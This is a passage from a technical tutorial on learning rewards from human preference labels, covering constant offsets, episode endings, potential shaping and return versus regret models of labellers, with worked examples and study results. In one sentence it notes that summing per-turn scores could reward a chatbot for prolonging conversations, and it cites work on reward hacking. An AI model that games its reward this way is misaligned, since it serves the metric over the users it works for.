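| Labeller prefers the short route to the long one | 82.3% | 17.7% |
| Labeller prefers Start, A, Exit to Start, B, C | 50% | 50% |

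Every two-step segment has a return of −1.9 under the first reward and 1.9 under the second, so a labeller who sees only two-step segments chooses between them with equal probability under both rewards.

Discounting makes the offset harder to detect in long episodes. With $\gamma = 0.9$, adding $c$ to the reward at every step changes the difference in return between episodes of $n = 60$ and $m = 50$ steps by only $0.034c$. Without discounting, the change is $c(n-m) = 10c$.

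### When the offset changes the best policy

If every episode lasts the same number of steps, adding a constant $c$ to the reward at each step changes all returns equally, so the best policy stays the same. This also holds for a task that never ends, where every return changes by $c/(1-\gamma)$.

The endless case is an instance of potential shaping. Give every state the same potential, $\Phi = -c/(1-\gamma)$. Shaping then adds

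$$\gamma\Phi - \Phi = -(1-\gamma)\,\Phi = c$$

to every step. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, use this equivalence and warn that it fails when the task has terminal states, because the potential there has to be zero.

For a fixed horizon of $T$ steps, the potential must shrink as the end approaches:

$$\Phi_t = -c\,\frac{1-\gamma^{T-t}}{1-\gamma}$$

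This potential again adds exactly $c$ at each step and reaches zero at time $T$. $\Phi$ is a function of the state only if the state includes the time. More generally, an offset is potential shaping exactly when the state determines how many steps are left. In the example, A, B, C and D have 1, 3, 2 and 1 steps left, but the start has either 2 or 4, so the offset can change the best action only at the start.

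An offset of $c = 2$ becomes harmless if it is added through a potential of −20 in every non-terminal state and 0 at the exit. Ordinary steps then gain 2, but the step into the exit gains 20, the discounted value of receiving 2 per step forever. The short route now has a return of 18.1 and the long one 16.561, still 1.539 apart. A plain offset leaves out this final payment, so the agent loses future bonuses by leaving.

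The effect can be much larger than a longer route. Suppose the agent could also wait in A indefinitely. With a reward of +1 per step, waiting forever is worth 10 and leaving at once is worth 1, so the agent would never reach the exit. Knox and colleagues give a similar example of a grid where each step gives a reward of -1 until the agent reaches a goal. If the reward per step becomes positive, every optimal policy avoids the goal.

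A negative offset has the opposite effect. Suppose the start also has the emergency exit from the previous section, which ends the episode at once with a reward of −10. The short route is much better because its return is −1.9. After subtracting 10 from every step, the emergency exit has a return of −20 and the short route −20.9. The agent now takes the emergency exit because it ends the negative rewards sooner.

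Rewards written by hand can have the same fault. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which studies rewards written by language models, warns that a bonus repeated at every step can favour longer trajectories or delayed termination. A bonus given once for reaching a milestone doesn't accumulate, although it can still change which trajectory is best.

### What comes after the exit

Holding the reward after termination at zero is an assumption about how people judge. Suppose a labeller assigns $r$ to each step in the building and $e$ to each step after leaving it. A route of $n$ steps is then worth

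$$\frac{r - \gamma^n (r-e)}{1-\gamma}$$

The first term is the same for every route, so preferences between route lengths depend only on $r - e$. A labeller with $r = 1$ and $e = 2$, who enjoys being in the building but has something better to do afterwards, would prefer the short route 82.3% of the time. A labeller with $r = -1$ and $e = 0$ would do the same.

Knox and colleagues raise this concern about their own method. If finishing frees the agent for other worthwhile tasks, people may assign value to the time afterwards. This matters most when labellers imagine different things happening after the episode. With $r = -1$, a labeller who pictures the robot switched off ($e = 0$) prefers the short route 82.3% of the time, while one who pictures it moving on to a job worth 2 per step prefers it 99% of the time. A learner that pools their answers would estimate a reward per step that is right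 for neither. Telling labellers what happens after the episode avoids some of this confusion.

### What demonstrations add

A demonstrator who goes straight to the exit gives information about the offset that comparisons between trajectories of equal length can't. If each step has a reward of $-1 + c$, the short route beats the long one by $1.539(1-c)$. An optimal demonstrator who always takes the short route therefore rules out every $c$ of 1 or more, including the offset of 2 that made the long route better. Every $c$ below 1 remains possible.

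If a demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational with a known $\beta$, how often it takes the short route determines the offset exactly. With $\beta = 1$, taking the short route 82.3% of the time implies $1.539(1-c) = 1.539$, so $c = 0$. Even a few trips can settle the sign of the reward. A demonstrator with a reward of +1 per step would take the short route only 17.7% of the time, so five short trips in a row favour a reward of −1 per step over +1 by about 2,200 to 1.

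Noisy comparisons of single steps determine every difference between two rewards, but not the constant offset added to all rewards. Demonstrations can reveal that offset, except in tasks with a fixed horizon, where the agent doesn't need it.

### Segments that end early

Labellers can also supply the missing number if some of the segments they compare end sooner than others. Researchers can give all segments the same nominal length by padding the shorter ones with steps in the terminal (or absorbing) state. In the example, they could compare C, D, Exit with D, Exit, Exit. The second segment has one real step and one padded step with a reward of 0, so its return is −1, compared with −1.9 for the first. A labeller with $\beta = 1$ prefers the second segment 71.1% of the time. If the reward for each real step were +1 instead, the labeller would prefer it 28.9% of the time.

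The reward for the padded step has to stay at 0, so a learner can no longer add a constant to all the rewards in the data.

In an experiment by Knox and colleagues, the return model failed when the two segments in each pair always had the same number of steps before termination. People compared three-step segments of a delivery vehicle's drive through a grid. Reaching the destination gave 50 and hitting a sheep gave −50, and both ended the episode. Most moves carried a small fuel penalty. A reward fitted with the return model to the first 1,437 labels, all from such equal-length pairs, led to driving that scored −12.7, on a scale where random driving scores 0 and optimal driving scores 1.

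The researchers then collected labels on two new kinds of pair. Some compared a segment that ended the episode with one that didn't. Others compared a segment that reached a terminal state with a copy that had one or two steps removed from the front and the same number of padded steps added at the end. When the researchers divided the full set of 1,812 labels into ten parts, the return model learned near-optimal driving from every part, using only about 180 labels each time. When they removed just the pairs with early endings from the full set, the score fell back to −12.7. The amount of data can't explain this drop, because well over a thousand labels remained and 180 had been enough before.

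A weaker version of the same pattern appeared with simulated labels in 100 random grids. In both experiments, a learner using the regret model did equally well with and without early endings, because an offset can change which actions are optimal and therefore their regret.

Ordinary data collection may not produce enough of these pairs. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) generated segments from random actions to imitate a more realistic procedure. Even after they had trained people to judge by return, the learned reward often led to poor driving. They then added 50 pairs in which one segment reached the destination in fewer than three steps and the other was still going after three. With these pairs, the return model produced near-optimal driving more often at every dataset size. The labels for the 50 pairs came from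 the true reward, which nobody would have in practice, so the experiment is better evidence for the diagnosis than for the remedy. In the earlier delivery study, however, people provided the labels.

Padding does not always remove the problem. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, simulated labellers who judged by regret and fitted a return model to their answers. For such labels, the highest learned reward in every state should be 0. Padding brought these maxima closer to 0 at every dataset size, but they did not reach it. Such small errors can still give the agent an arbitrary reason to seek or avoid the end of an episode.

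They compared agents that maximised the return of the learned function with agents that took the highest-valued action in each state. To predict which would do better, they looked at loops, segments that begin and end in the same state. Without discounting, an agent that maximises return will repeat a loop with a positive return forever and never finish. If every loop has a negative return, looping forever gives a return of minus infinity, so the agent will finish. The two kinds of agent performed differently in 75 of 1,080 runs, and the sign of the best loop's return correctly predicted which would do better in 73 of these. In the other two, both were close to optimal.

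Loops are useful for this purpose because, without discounting, the potentials at a loop's two ends cancel, so shaping doesn't change its return, but an offset of $c$ per step changes it by $c$ times the number of steps.

### Removing differences in length

Christiano and colleagues avoided the problem by removing all variable-length episodes, because they were concerned that the end of an episode reveals the task. For example, ending an episode when a robot falls over indicates that falling matters, even if no human has said so.

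In their robot tasks, they replaced these endings with a penalty for leaving the permitted range, which the agent had to learn about from the labels. In the Atari games, they still reset the game when it was over but didn't tell the agent about lost lives or game endings, so the agent experienced one continuous episode. When a program replaced the human labeller, its labels were based on a reward that included a penalty for the end of the game, except in Pong.

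The rule for when an episode ends can provide enough information to solve a task. Müller and Kudenko note that if every step has the same reward, a positive reward makes the agent prolong the episode and a negative one makes it finish as soon as possible. In CartPole, a standard test, the episode ends when a pole falls. An agent that maximises a learned reward of +1 for everything will therefore learn to balance the pole, even though the reward contains no information about poles. In the two-route example, the same reward makes the agent take the wrong route.

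For this reason, the documentation for *imitation*, an open-source library for learning rewards and behaviour from people, carries the warning "Variable Horizon Environments Considered Harmful". It adds that someone has to design each environment's termination conditions carefully by hand. A related project, *seals*, offers modified versions of common benchmarks. According to its entry on ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, *seals* gives Atari games episodes of constant length and removes other hidden sources of reward information from simulated robot tasks.

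These benchmarks prevent a method from succeeding just because its offset has a helpful sign, but they can't test whether the method finds the right offset, since every offset leads to the same behaviour. A method that does well on them may still fail when the agent can end the episode early, as in a building with an exit. Knox and colleagues advise researchers who force a fixed horizon to explain how this affects which policies are optimal.

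### Normalising the reward

If the data don't fix the offset, some part of the learning method will set it. Christiano and colleagues rescaled their learned rewards to have a mean of zero and a constant standard deviation, partly because the labels don't determine the rewards' offset. The choice of mean couldn't change the agent's goal in their tasks, because the episodes had no variable endings, but it can in a task that the agent can end.

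Suppose the step from Start to A has a reward of −2 and all other steps still have −1. The short route is still better, with a return of −2.9 against −3.439. If the data contain equally many trips on each route, the average reward is −7/6. Subtracting this average gives −0.833 for the step to A and +0.167 for every other step:

| | Short route | Long route | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original rewards | −2.9 | −3.439 | Short |
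| Rewards with a mean of zero | −0.683 | 0.573 | Long |

Normalising a reward function's mean can therefore ruin it, even if the labels had determined the offset correctly. Dividing by the standard deviation is safer because positive scaling doesn't change the best policy.

Knox and colleagues list L2 regularisation and a tanh function at the output as two other devices that researchers have used. L2 regularisation penalises large squared values. If it applies to the rewards themselves and the labels don't determine the offset, it favours a mean of zero over the penalised steps, with the same consequences as subtracting the mean. A tanh function limits every reward to between −1 and 1, which excludes very large offsets but still allows both signs. Knox and colleagues observe that the papers using these devices don't discuss the implied assumptions about the person's goals.

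### How long the segments should be

Longer segments make early endings possible and also provide information about discounting. A one-step segment contains no later reward, so $\gamma$ does not appear in its return. Suppose the emergency exit has a reward of −3 instead of −10 and the only alternative is the long route. The long route has a return of −3.439 with $\gamma = 0.9$, which makes the emergency exit better, but a return of −1.875 with $\gamma = 0.5$, which makes the long route better. Labels on single steps would be the same for both values of $\gamma$.

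A single real step can't end early either, so to determine the constant offset from segments of length 1, a researcher would have to show a step taken entirely after the episode ended. Asking someone to judge that step is as odd as asking them to compare a step with nothing.

Knox and colleagues tested segments of 1 to 20 steps in 30 simulated grids. With the return model, longer segments generally led to good policies more often, especially when the simulated labellers made no errors. They suggest that longer segments cover more combinations of events, although it becomes harder to work out which step a label refers to. Some of the gain may also come from segments that end early, since a 20-step random walk is more likely to reach a terminal state than a 2-step walk.

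Christiano and colleagues found that a longer clip was more helpful than a shorter one but gave less information per frame. With very short clips, raters spent much of their time working out what was happening. The researchers therefore chose the shortest clips for which judging time was roughly proportional to length. This is a sensible way to use labelling time, but it doesn't guarantee that any pair will reveal the offset.

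Chatbot training often uses segments of length 1 in a different sense. Knox and colleagues (2023) point out that developers commonly treat each response as one action and ignore later turns. An offset then adds the same amount to every response's score, so it doesn't change which one is best. If developers instead summed the scores over a conversation that the model could prolong, a positive offset would favour keeping the user talking.

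### Potentials where an episode is cut off

Training often stops an episode after a fixed number of steps, whether or not the agent has finished. Potential shaping can then change the best policy. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (Cipollone, De Giacomo and colleagues, 2023) explains that stopping in state $s_n$ leaves the term $\gamma^n \Phi(s_n)$ in the shaped return, and this term depends on where the agent is when the episode stops. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) concludes that maximising the shaped return is then a different problem from maximising the original one.

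Suppose D has a potential of 5 and every other state 0. The step from C to D now has a reward of 3.5 and the step from D to the exit −6. Over the complete long route these changes cancel. If training stops after three steps, only the gain remains:

| Training episode | Short route | Long route | Better route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete, original reward | −1.9 | −3.439 | Short |
| Complete, shaped reward | −1.9 | −3.439 | Short |
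| Cut after 3 steps, original reward | −1.9 | −2.71 | Short |
| Cut after 3 steps, shaped reward | −1.9 | 0.935 | Long |

The usual remedy is to set the potential to zero wherever an episode stops. Müller and Kudenko do this at both cut-offs and real terminal states. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the more general requirement that whatever remains at the boundary must not depend on the agent's actions. Setting the potential to zero is one simple way to meet this requirement.

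Cipollone and colleagues deliberately leave the final potential in place. If only the goal has a reward and the final potential is set to zero, all unsuccessful episodes from the same start have the same return, so the agent can't tell which came closest to the goal. They use the biased reward to guide exploration, while a second learner learns the policy from the same experience with the original reward. This keeps the guidance without letting the bias affect the final policy, but it requires access to the original reward.

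A learned reward poses a harder problem because nobody knows what potential it contains. Comparisons of complete trajectories leave the potentials of later states open, so the fitted reward may include a potential of 5 at D without any sign of it in the labels. The designer can't set an unknown potential to zero at the cut-off. There are three ways around this:

- Train on complete episodes, so that the potential cancels.
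- Have people compare trajectories that stop at the same point as the training episodes. A potential at the cut-off then changes the preference rates, so the labels reveal it.
- Treat the cut-off as an interruption and add the estimated value of the state where the episode stopped.

The third option works because shaping lowers the value of a state by its potential. The learner adds $\gamma^n(V(s_n) - \Phi(s_n))$, and the $-\gamma^n\Phi(s_n)$ part cancels the leftover term. In the example, D has a value of −6 under the shaped reward, so the cut long route is worth $0.935 - 0.729 \times 6 = -3.439$, which is the correct value. Errors in the learner's value estimate make the cancellation inexact.

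### Finding and fixing an arbitrary offset

The following procedure uses the labels, the learned reward and a way to compute or train a policy.

1. Check whether the agent's choices can change the length of an episode. If every episode lasts equally long, or none ever ends, the offset doesn't matter.
2. Add a test constant such as 1 to the learned reward of every non-terminal step, keep the reward after termination at 0, and recompute the loss on the labels. If the loss stays the same, the labels contain no information about the offset. Counting the pairs whose segments have different numbers of steps before termination should confirm this.
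3. Find the best policy for a range of offsets. In the example with the emergency exit at −10, the short route is best for every $c$ between −9 and 1. If the policy is the same across all plausible offsets, there is no need to fix the offset more precisely.
4. If the policy does change, collect labels on pairs that end at different times. Include every kind of ending, because the reward for reaching a destination may differ from the reward for a crash. If discounting is strong, use short episodes. Demonstrations that reach the goal can help if such labels are hard to get.
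5. Fit the reward again with the new data, including the padded steps. Afterwards, rescale it if necessary but don't shift its mean.

Before refitting, a single pair gives a rough estimate of the correction. Let $L_{\text{obs}}$ be the observed log-odds of preferring the shorter episode and $L_{\text{pred}}$ the log-odds that the current reward predicts. If the rest of the reward is right, the constant to add is

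$$c = -\frac{L_{\text{obs}} - L_{\text{pred}}}{\beta} \cdot \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma^m - \gamma^n}$$

Suppose a learner trained on two-step segments has arrived at a reward of +1 per step. It predicts log-odds of −1.539 for the short route, but the labels give +1.539. The formula gives a correction of $-3.078/1.539 = -2$, and adding this to +1 restores the original reward of −1. With a hundred independent labels on this pair, the estimated correction would have a standard error of about 0.17, easily precise enough to choose the right route here.

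If the reward is too high, the most obvious sign is that the agent approaches the goal and then circles or waits until the time limit. Its score under the learned reward rises with episode length while its success rate falls. If the reward is too low, the agent ends episodes as quickly as it can, for example by crashing, even when the goal is within reach. Another warning sign is that repeated training on the same labels produces some agents that finish and others that don't.

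Long episodes can have other causes. Christiano and colleagues trained a Pong agent on labels collected only at the beginning of training, and it sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which led to endless rallies. They attributed this to a reward model that captured only part of the true reward. A constant shift can't supply the missing reward for scoring. Before collecting labels to fix an offset, it is therefore worth checking whether shifting the learned reward and retraining the agent produces the intended behavior.

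## Finding out whether labellers judge return or regret

So far, we have assumed that the labeller judges a segment by the reward in it. Such a labeller finds the steps from Start to A and from Start to B equally good, even though most people would probably prefer the one that ends closer to the exit. Knox and colleagues propose that people instead judge how good the decisions in a segment were. If they are right, comparisons reveal no more about the reward than a noisy demonstrator's policy does.

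### The regret of a segment

The regret of an action is the expected return that the agent gives up by taking it instead of the best one, which is the negated optimal advantage. For a segment of $n$ steps,

$$\text{regret}(\zeta) = -\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} \gamma^t A^*(s_t, a_t)$$

The regret model puts the negated regret in the place of the return in the Boltzmann formula:

$$P(\zeta_2 \text{ preferred to } \zeta_1) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta\,(\text{regret}(\zeta_1) - \text{regret}(\zeta_2))}}$$

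If every action has only one possible outcome, the values of the states in the middle cancel and the regret becomes

$$\text{regret}(\zeta) = V^*(s_0) - \bigl(G(\zeta) + \gamma^n V^*(s_n)\bigr)$$

Regret is the best return available at the start, minus the reward collected and the best return still available at the end. In the two-route example, B has a value of −2.71, so the step from Start to B has a regret of −1.9 − (−1 − 0.9 × 2.71) = 1.539. The step from Start to A has a regret of 0. With $\beta = 1$, a labeller who judges by regret prefers the step to A 82.3% of the time.

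Knox and colleagues illustrate the difference with two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car drives towards the wall, and the clip ends just before the crash. In the second, the car starts on the verge of crashing but escapes with a scrape. Suppose a scrape has a reward of −5, a crash −100 and everything else 0. The first clip has a return of 0 and the second −5, so the return model predicts that labellers will prefer the first. But the first driver turned a safe situation into a certain crash, which gives a regret of 100, while the second did as well as anyone could, which gives a regret of 0, so the regret model predicts that labellers will prefer the second.

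The return and regret models predict the same preferences between complete trajectories that start in the same state of a deterministic task. Both trajectories have the same start value and an end value of 0, so their difference in regret equals their difference in return. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) compares complete trajectories partly for this reason. Its simulated labels therefore test the repair method without also testing whether the method's model of the labeller is right.

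When transitions are random, a good decision can turn out badly and a bad one can turn out well. For example, a lift goes from Start to A or B with equal chance, for a reward of −1. Taking it has an optimal advantage of −0.77, so the regret is 0.77 wherever it stops. The formula for deterministic tasks would instead give a regret of 0 if it stops at A and 1.539 if it stops at B. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues treat this outcome-based version as a separate model, in which people judge the change in expected return. Under that model, buying a lottery ticket counts as good if the ticket wins, whereas under the regret model it is a bad decision even then.

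### Why regret comparisons fix the optimal policies

Suppose unlimited labels cover every pair of segments of some fixed length. Knox and colleagues prove that any reward and discount that fit these labels have the same optimal policies as the true ones. The proof has four steps:

1. A reward and discount that fit must reproduce every preference rate, so they rank the segments by regret in the same order as the true ones do.
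2. Regret is never negative, and an agent can achieve a regret of 0 from any state by acting optimally. The segments at the top of the ranking are therefore exactly those that contain only optimal actions.
3. Every optimal action appears in one of these segments, because the agent can take it and then continue optimally. No suboptimal action does. The top of the ranking thus identifies the optimal actions in every state.
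4. The optimal policies are the ones that take only these actions.

The first step requires only that labellers prefer the segment with less regret more than half the time and split evenly when the regrets are equal. Error-free and noisy labels both meet this condition, so the proof doesn't rely on the pattern of mistakes. Regret labels also show whether to take the gamble from the earlier section, because an error-free labeller prefers the decision to gamble, whatever its outcome, exactly when gambling is optimal.

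No single level of return marks good behaviour in every state. The best segment from a bad state can have a lower return than the worst segment from a good state, so the segments ranked highest by return may give no information about how to act in the bad state.

Changing the offset or discount can leave return-based comparisons of single steps unchanged, but it affects regret whenever it changes which action is best. The table shows both effects for $\beta = 1$. The last two rows use the earlier choice between the long route and an emergency exit with a reward of −3.

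| Task | First option | Second option | Judging by return | Judging by regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of −1 per step | Start, A | Start, B | 50% | 82.3% |
| Reward of +1 per step | Start, A | Start, B | 50% | 17.7% |
| Emergency exit, $\gamma = 0.9$ | Emergency exit | Start, B | 11.9% | 60.8% |
| Emergency exit, $\gamma = 0.5$ | Emergency exit | Start, B | 11.9% | 24.5% |

Under the theorem, the learner may still find a wrong discount, along with a reward that compensates for it so that the two together lead to the right actions. The guarantee does not cover later use of that reward with a different discount.

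### What else they fix

Regret depends on the reward only through the optimal advantage. Skalse and colleagues proved that the optimal advantage leaves the same ambiguity about the reward as a Boltzmann-rational policy. Regret comparisons therefore can't rule out any reward that Boltzmann-rational demonstrations allow, no matter how long the segments are or how the labeller makes mistakes.

With a known $\beta$, comparisons judged by regret also reveal at least as much about the reward function as demonstrations do. Compare a single step that takes action $a$ in state $s$ with one that takes the best action there. The log-odds of preferring the first, divided by $\beta$, equal $A^*(s,a)$. Doing this for every state and action recovers the whole advantage function, so comparisons and demonstrations narrow the reward function to the same equivalence class. Longer segments give the same result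 if both continue optimally after the first step.

Giving A a potential of 1 shows how much is lost. The percentages are again the rates at which a labeller with $\beta = 1$ prefers the first option:

| First option | Second option | By return, original reward | By return, shaped reward | By regret, either reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, A, Exit | Start, B, C, D, Exit | 82.3% | 82.3% | 82.3% |
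| Start, A | Start, B | 50% | 71.1% | 82.3% |
| A, Exit | D, Exit | 50% | 26.9% | 50% |
| Start, A | Nothing | 26.9% | 47.5% | 50% |

Comparisons of segments by return fixed all ten rewards in the example. Comparisons by regret fix five numbers, as noisy demonstrations do.

Comparisons also lose their other advantages when labellers judge by regret. A labeller who judges by return can reveal whether one starting place is better than another, but one who judges by regret can't, because an optimal journey has a regret of 0 wherever it starts. A labeller who judges by regret also can't show whether the two lift rides have rewards of −1 and −1 or 0 and −2, so the learner may choose a reward that recommends the wrong route once someone repairs the lift.

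Labels based on the change in expected return would preserve the information about the lift. Their score for a single step is

$$R(s,a,s') + \gamma V^*(s') - V^*(s)$$

which is the true reward after shaping with its own optimal value function. If two rewards give the same scores for all possible transitions, they differ on those transitions only by shaping with the difference between their value functions. Successor redistribution among possible outcomes would change the scores, so the labels rule it out. In a task with random transitions, it therefore matters whether labellers give credit for luck.

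Error-free regret labels contain less information than noisy ones but more than optimal demonstrations. With the medium route added, an optimal demonstrator always takes the short route. An error-free labeller who compares first steps also reveals that the medium route is better than the long one, but not by how much.

### What people did in the delivery study

To find out which model describes people better, Knox and colleagues recruited 143 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Participants learned the rules of the delivery task, with rewards expressed in dollars, and drove the vehicle themselves. Each then judged 40 to 50 pairs of three-step segments on a 10 × 10 grid and could also answer "same" or "can't tell". The researchers discarded the "can't tell" answers. They also removed 58 people who did poorly on a comprehension test and 35 who had preferred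 hitting a sheep to not hitting one. This left 1,812 labels from 50 people.

They fitted each model's temperature to part of the data and tested it on the rest. The last column converts the average loss into the probability that the model typically gave to the answer people chose:

| Model | Average loss | Typical probability |
|---|---|---|
| Coin toss | 0.693 | 50% |
| Return | 0.620 | 53.8% |
| Regret | 0.573 | 56.4% |
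| Free weights on start value, return and end value | 0.548 | 57.8% |

The regret model fits better, but people's answers remain hard to predict with any of these models. The researchers chose many pairs because return and regret favour different segments in them, so the regret model's advantage would probably be smaller on randomly drawn pairs.

The free weights match neither model. Relative to a weight of 1 on the return, people gave the value of the final state a weight of 0.94 and the value of the first state a weight of −0.53. The regret model assumes 1 and −1, and the return model assumes 0 for both. People therefore gave almost as much weight to where the vehicle ended up as the regret model assumes, but only about half as much to where it began.

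A simpler test also suggests that these states influence preferences. Among pairs with the same difference in return, people tended to prefer the segment in which the vehicle's situation improved more. The difference in return can't explain this effect because it was the same for all these pairs.

When the researchers split the labels into 20 to 100 small datasets, of about 90 to 18 labels each, the regret model also led to near-optimal driving more often than the return model did. With larger datasets, both models always led to near-optimal driving, though the regret model usually scored slightly higher. The model with free weights predicted people's answers best but never produced near-optimal driving more often than the regret model.

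These participants knew the reward function and could see the whole map, so planning ahead was easier than in many real tasks. But the researchers designed the grid so that bad driving was easy to recognise and optimal driving was hard to work out, and the regret model still did better. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* also says that return-based labels for segments don't match human judgements, but it relies on this same study.

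Fitting the regret model takes more computation, because the optimal values change whenever the candidate reward does. To avoid solving the task again each time, Knox and colleagues prepared 70 policies in advance and calculated how often each one would encounter each feature of the grid, such as a coin or a roadblock. They could then quickly estimate the optimal values under any candidate reward by using the best of these policies. Choosing a suitable set of policies may be much harder in a large task.

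### Mistaking the advantage for a reward

Most systems fit the return model regardless of how people judge segments. Knox and colleagues (2023) ask what such a system learns from labels based on regret. Both models score a segment by adding up one number per step, which is the reward in the return model and the optimal advantage in the regret model. When labels are based on regret, a system that assumes the return model therefore learns the optimal advantage as its reward function.

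In the two-route example, it would learn the shaped reward that penalises only the step from Start to B, under which the right route is optimal. The learned reward also makes the right behaviour optimal in general. No advantage is positive, so no return can exceed 0, and every state has an action with an advantage of 0, so the agent can always achieve a return of 0. The best action in each state is therefore the one with the highest learned number, whatever the discount.

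The mistake can even speed up training, because the agent doesn't have to wait for later rewards to find out whether an action was good. In simulations by Knox and colleagues on 100 small grids, agents learned faster from an estimated advantage function than from the true reward, and faster still from the exact advantage function.

The mistake is harmless only if the highest learned number in every state is 0. Padded segments reduce deviations from 0 but don't eliminate them. One could also subtract the highest number in each state from all the numbers there. In 90 small grids, this removed any difference between maximising the return of the learned function and taking the action with the highest number.

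Knox and colleagues nevertheless advise against the subtraction, because it can ruin a reward learned from people who do judge by return. If people judged that way, the learner in the example would correctly infer a reward of −1 for every step. Subtracting the maximum in each state would change every reward to 0, so all routes would have the same return.

An advantage function can also fail when the environment changes. Suppose the learner stores one number for each state and action, and a renovation makes both actions in A lead to B instead of the exit. The route through A now takes five steps and has a true return of −4.095, which is worse than the −3.439 for going straight to B. The old advantages still penalise going straight to B by 1.539 and give 0 for everything else, so the agent goes through A. A learner that had found the true reward of −1 per step would adapt to the change and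 go straight to B.

Knox and colleagues see the regret interpretation as an improvement for chatbots. If the learned score for a response is a reward, the usual practice of ignoring later turns sets the discount to 0 without a good reason. A clarifying question, for example, may be worth little in itself but lead to a much better answer. If labellers already took the rest of the conversation into account, the score is an advantage, and choosing the highest-scoring response is correct for any discount. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) makes a similar case for reasoning tasks, arguing that people judge an unfinished solution against the best way it could have gone.

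The opposite mistake, fitting the regret model to labels based on return, did more damage in the 2022 simulations by Knox and colleagues. Marklund and Van Roy (2024) give a small example of this mistake in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*. An agent in a good state can stay for a slightly negative reward or move to a bad state for a reward of 0. Every later step in the bad state has a reward of −1. A labeller who compares single steps by return prefers moving. A learner that assumes the labels reflect regret infers that moving is the better decision, so the agent leaves the good state.

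### Steering the labellers

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tried to influence people to answer as a model predicts, rather than looking for a model that fits people's answers. They used the delivery task again and compared the answers of people they had influenced with those of a control group.

The first experiment displayed each segment's return or regret next to it, without telling people to use the number. The judgements of these two groups, of 39 and 43 people, were significantly closer to the model matching the number they saw than those of the 42 people in the control group. This shows that people's judgements can shift, but a real project couldn't display these numbers because the reward is unknown.

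Training labellers can work even when the reward of the final task is unknown. The researchers taught groups of ten people to calculate return or regret, let them practise with feedback and then collected their labels. Both groups' labels moved significantly towards the intended model. In a new game with a spaceship and a different reward, only the training in return had a significant effect. The people trained in regret reported more difficulty concentrating and following the method, and the researchers suspect that the calculation tired them out. Regret training also had less room to improve the labels, because the untrained group's labels already fitted the regret model better than the return-trained group's labels fitted the return model.

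The cheapest method is to change the question, which the researchers tested with nine people per group:

| Question | Intended model | Effect on the labels |
|---|---|---|
| "Which path do you prefer?" | None | Control group |
| "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" | Return | Small but significant shift towards return |
| "Which path reflects better decision-making?" | Regret | Slight shift towards regret, not significant |

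Both altered questions led to near-optimal driving more often than the neutral one when the learner used the matching model. With so few people, it is hard to know how well this would generalize to other tasks.

In another experiment, the researchers added tunnels that sent the vehicle to a random place, so that good decisions could lead to bad outcomes and vice versa. To encourage people to judge the change in expected return, they asked "Which path do you prefer to start with?" The answers moved significantly towards the regret model instead. Asking about decision-making had no significant effect. People may therefore interpret a question differently from the researcher who wrote it, so the resulting labels need checking.

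Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suggest deliberately collecting both kinds of labels. In the two-route example, comparing single steps by return shows that all the steps have the same reward, but not what it is. Regret labels with a known $\beta$ then determine that shared reward, just as noisy demonstrations do. Together, the two sets of labels determine every reward, which neither set does alone, but the learner has to know which question produced each label.

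### Labellers who misunderstand the task

To judge regret, a labeller has to know what the best action would have been. Knox and colleagues acknowledge that this is less realistic to expect of people with less expertise. Marklund and Van Roy make this their main objection, since people often want help from AI precisely because they don't know the best decision.

In one example, a robot should reach a treasure quickly. In one segment it moves one step to the left edge of a grid, and in the other it moves two steps towards the treasure. A labeller who believes that the robot can leave on the left and reappear on the right may prefer the first segment. If the grid doesn't work that way, a learner that assumes the labeller knows this will infer a large reward on the left, even though the preference came from a false belief about the grid.

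The same can happen in the two-route example. If the labeller wrongly believed that B had a door straight to the exit, they would consider the steps to A and B equally good decisions. A learner that knows the building and assumes the labeller judges regret would conclude that the long route is as good as the short one, perhaps by inferring that the step to B has a reward of 0.539.

Marklund and Van Roy propose that people judge the bootstrapped return, which is the reward in the segment plus the return they expect afterwards:

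$$\sum_{t=0}^{n-1} R(s_t,a_t) + V(s_n)$$

There is no discount here, and $V$ is whatever the labeller believes, right or wrong. The learner fits $R$ and $V$ together, so a false belief can go into $V$ without affecting the reward. For example, the segments Start → B → C and B → C both end at C, so whatever the labeller expects after C cancels, and their scores differ by the reward for the step from Start to B. Marklund and Van Roy prove that the learned reward gives the right preferences over infinite trajectories if the labeller judges segments by consistent beliefs about the future, even false ones.

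A simulation on a 5 × 5 grid recovered the same reward from two labellers, one of whom wrongly believed that the robot could pass through the walls. Learning a reasonably accurate reward took about 15,000 comparisons when the two segments being compared never ended in the same state. Learning was slower when the labellers' expectations had more influence on their answers, and faster when all segments ended in the same state.

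The model also works for people who judge by return, since the learner can set $V$ to 0. But it doesn't adjust for a bad starting position, while the people in the delivery study made about half of the full adjustment. Knox and colleagues tested a version that used the optimal values for $V$, and the regret model led to good driving at least as often as that version at every dataset size. The comparison favours the regret model in one respect, because the participants had learned how the task worked and had few false beliefs for the more flexible model to account for.

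*SP3O* (2026) uses another model of labellers' judgements that falls between return and regret. The model includes a version of the Q-function, so the last state and action can influence the judgement, but it is meant to require less knowledge of how the environment works than regret does.

### Three pairs that tell the models apart

Researchers can test their own labellers on a small task before collecting data for the real one. They need to teach people the rewards, as in the delivery study, and then show them pairs on which the models disagree. The two-route example with the lift is enough. The table gives the rate at which a labeller with $\beta = 1$ and correct beliefs prefers the first option, with discounting included in every model:

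| First option | Second option | Return | Regret | Change in expected return | Bootstrapped return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start, A | Start, B | 50% | 82.3% | 82.3% | 82.3% |
| A, Exit | Start, A, Exit | 71.1% | 50% | 50% | 71.1% |
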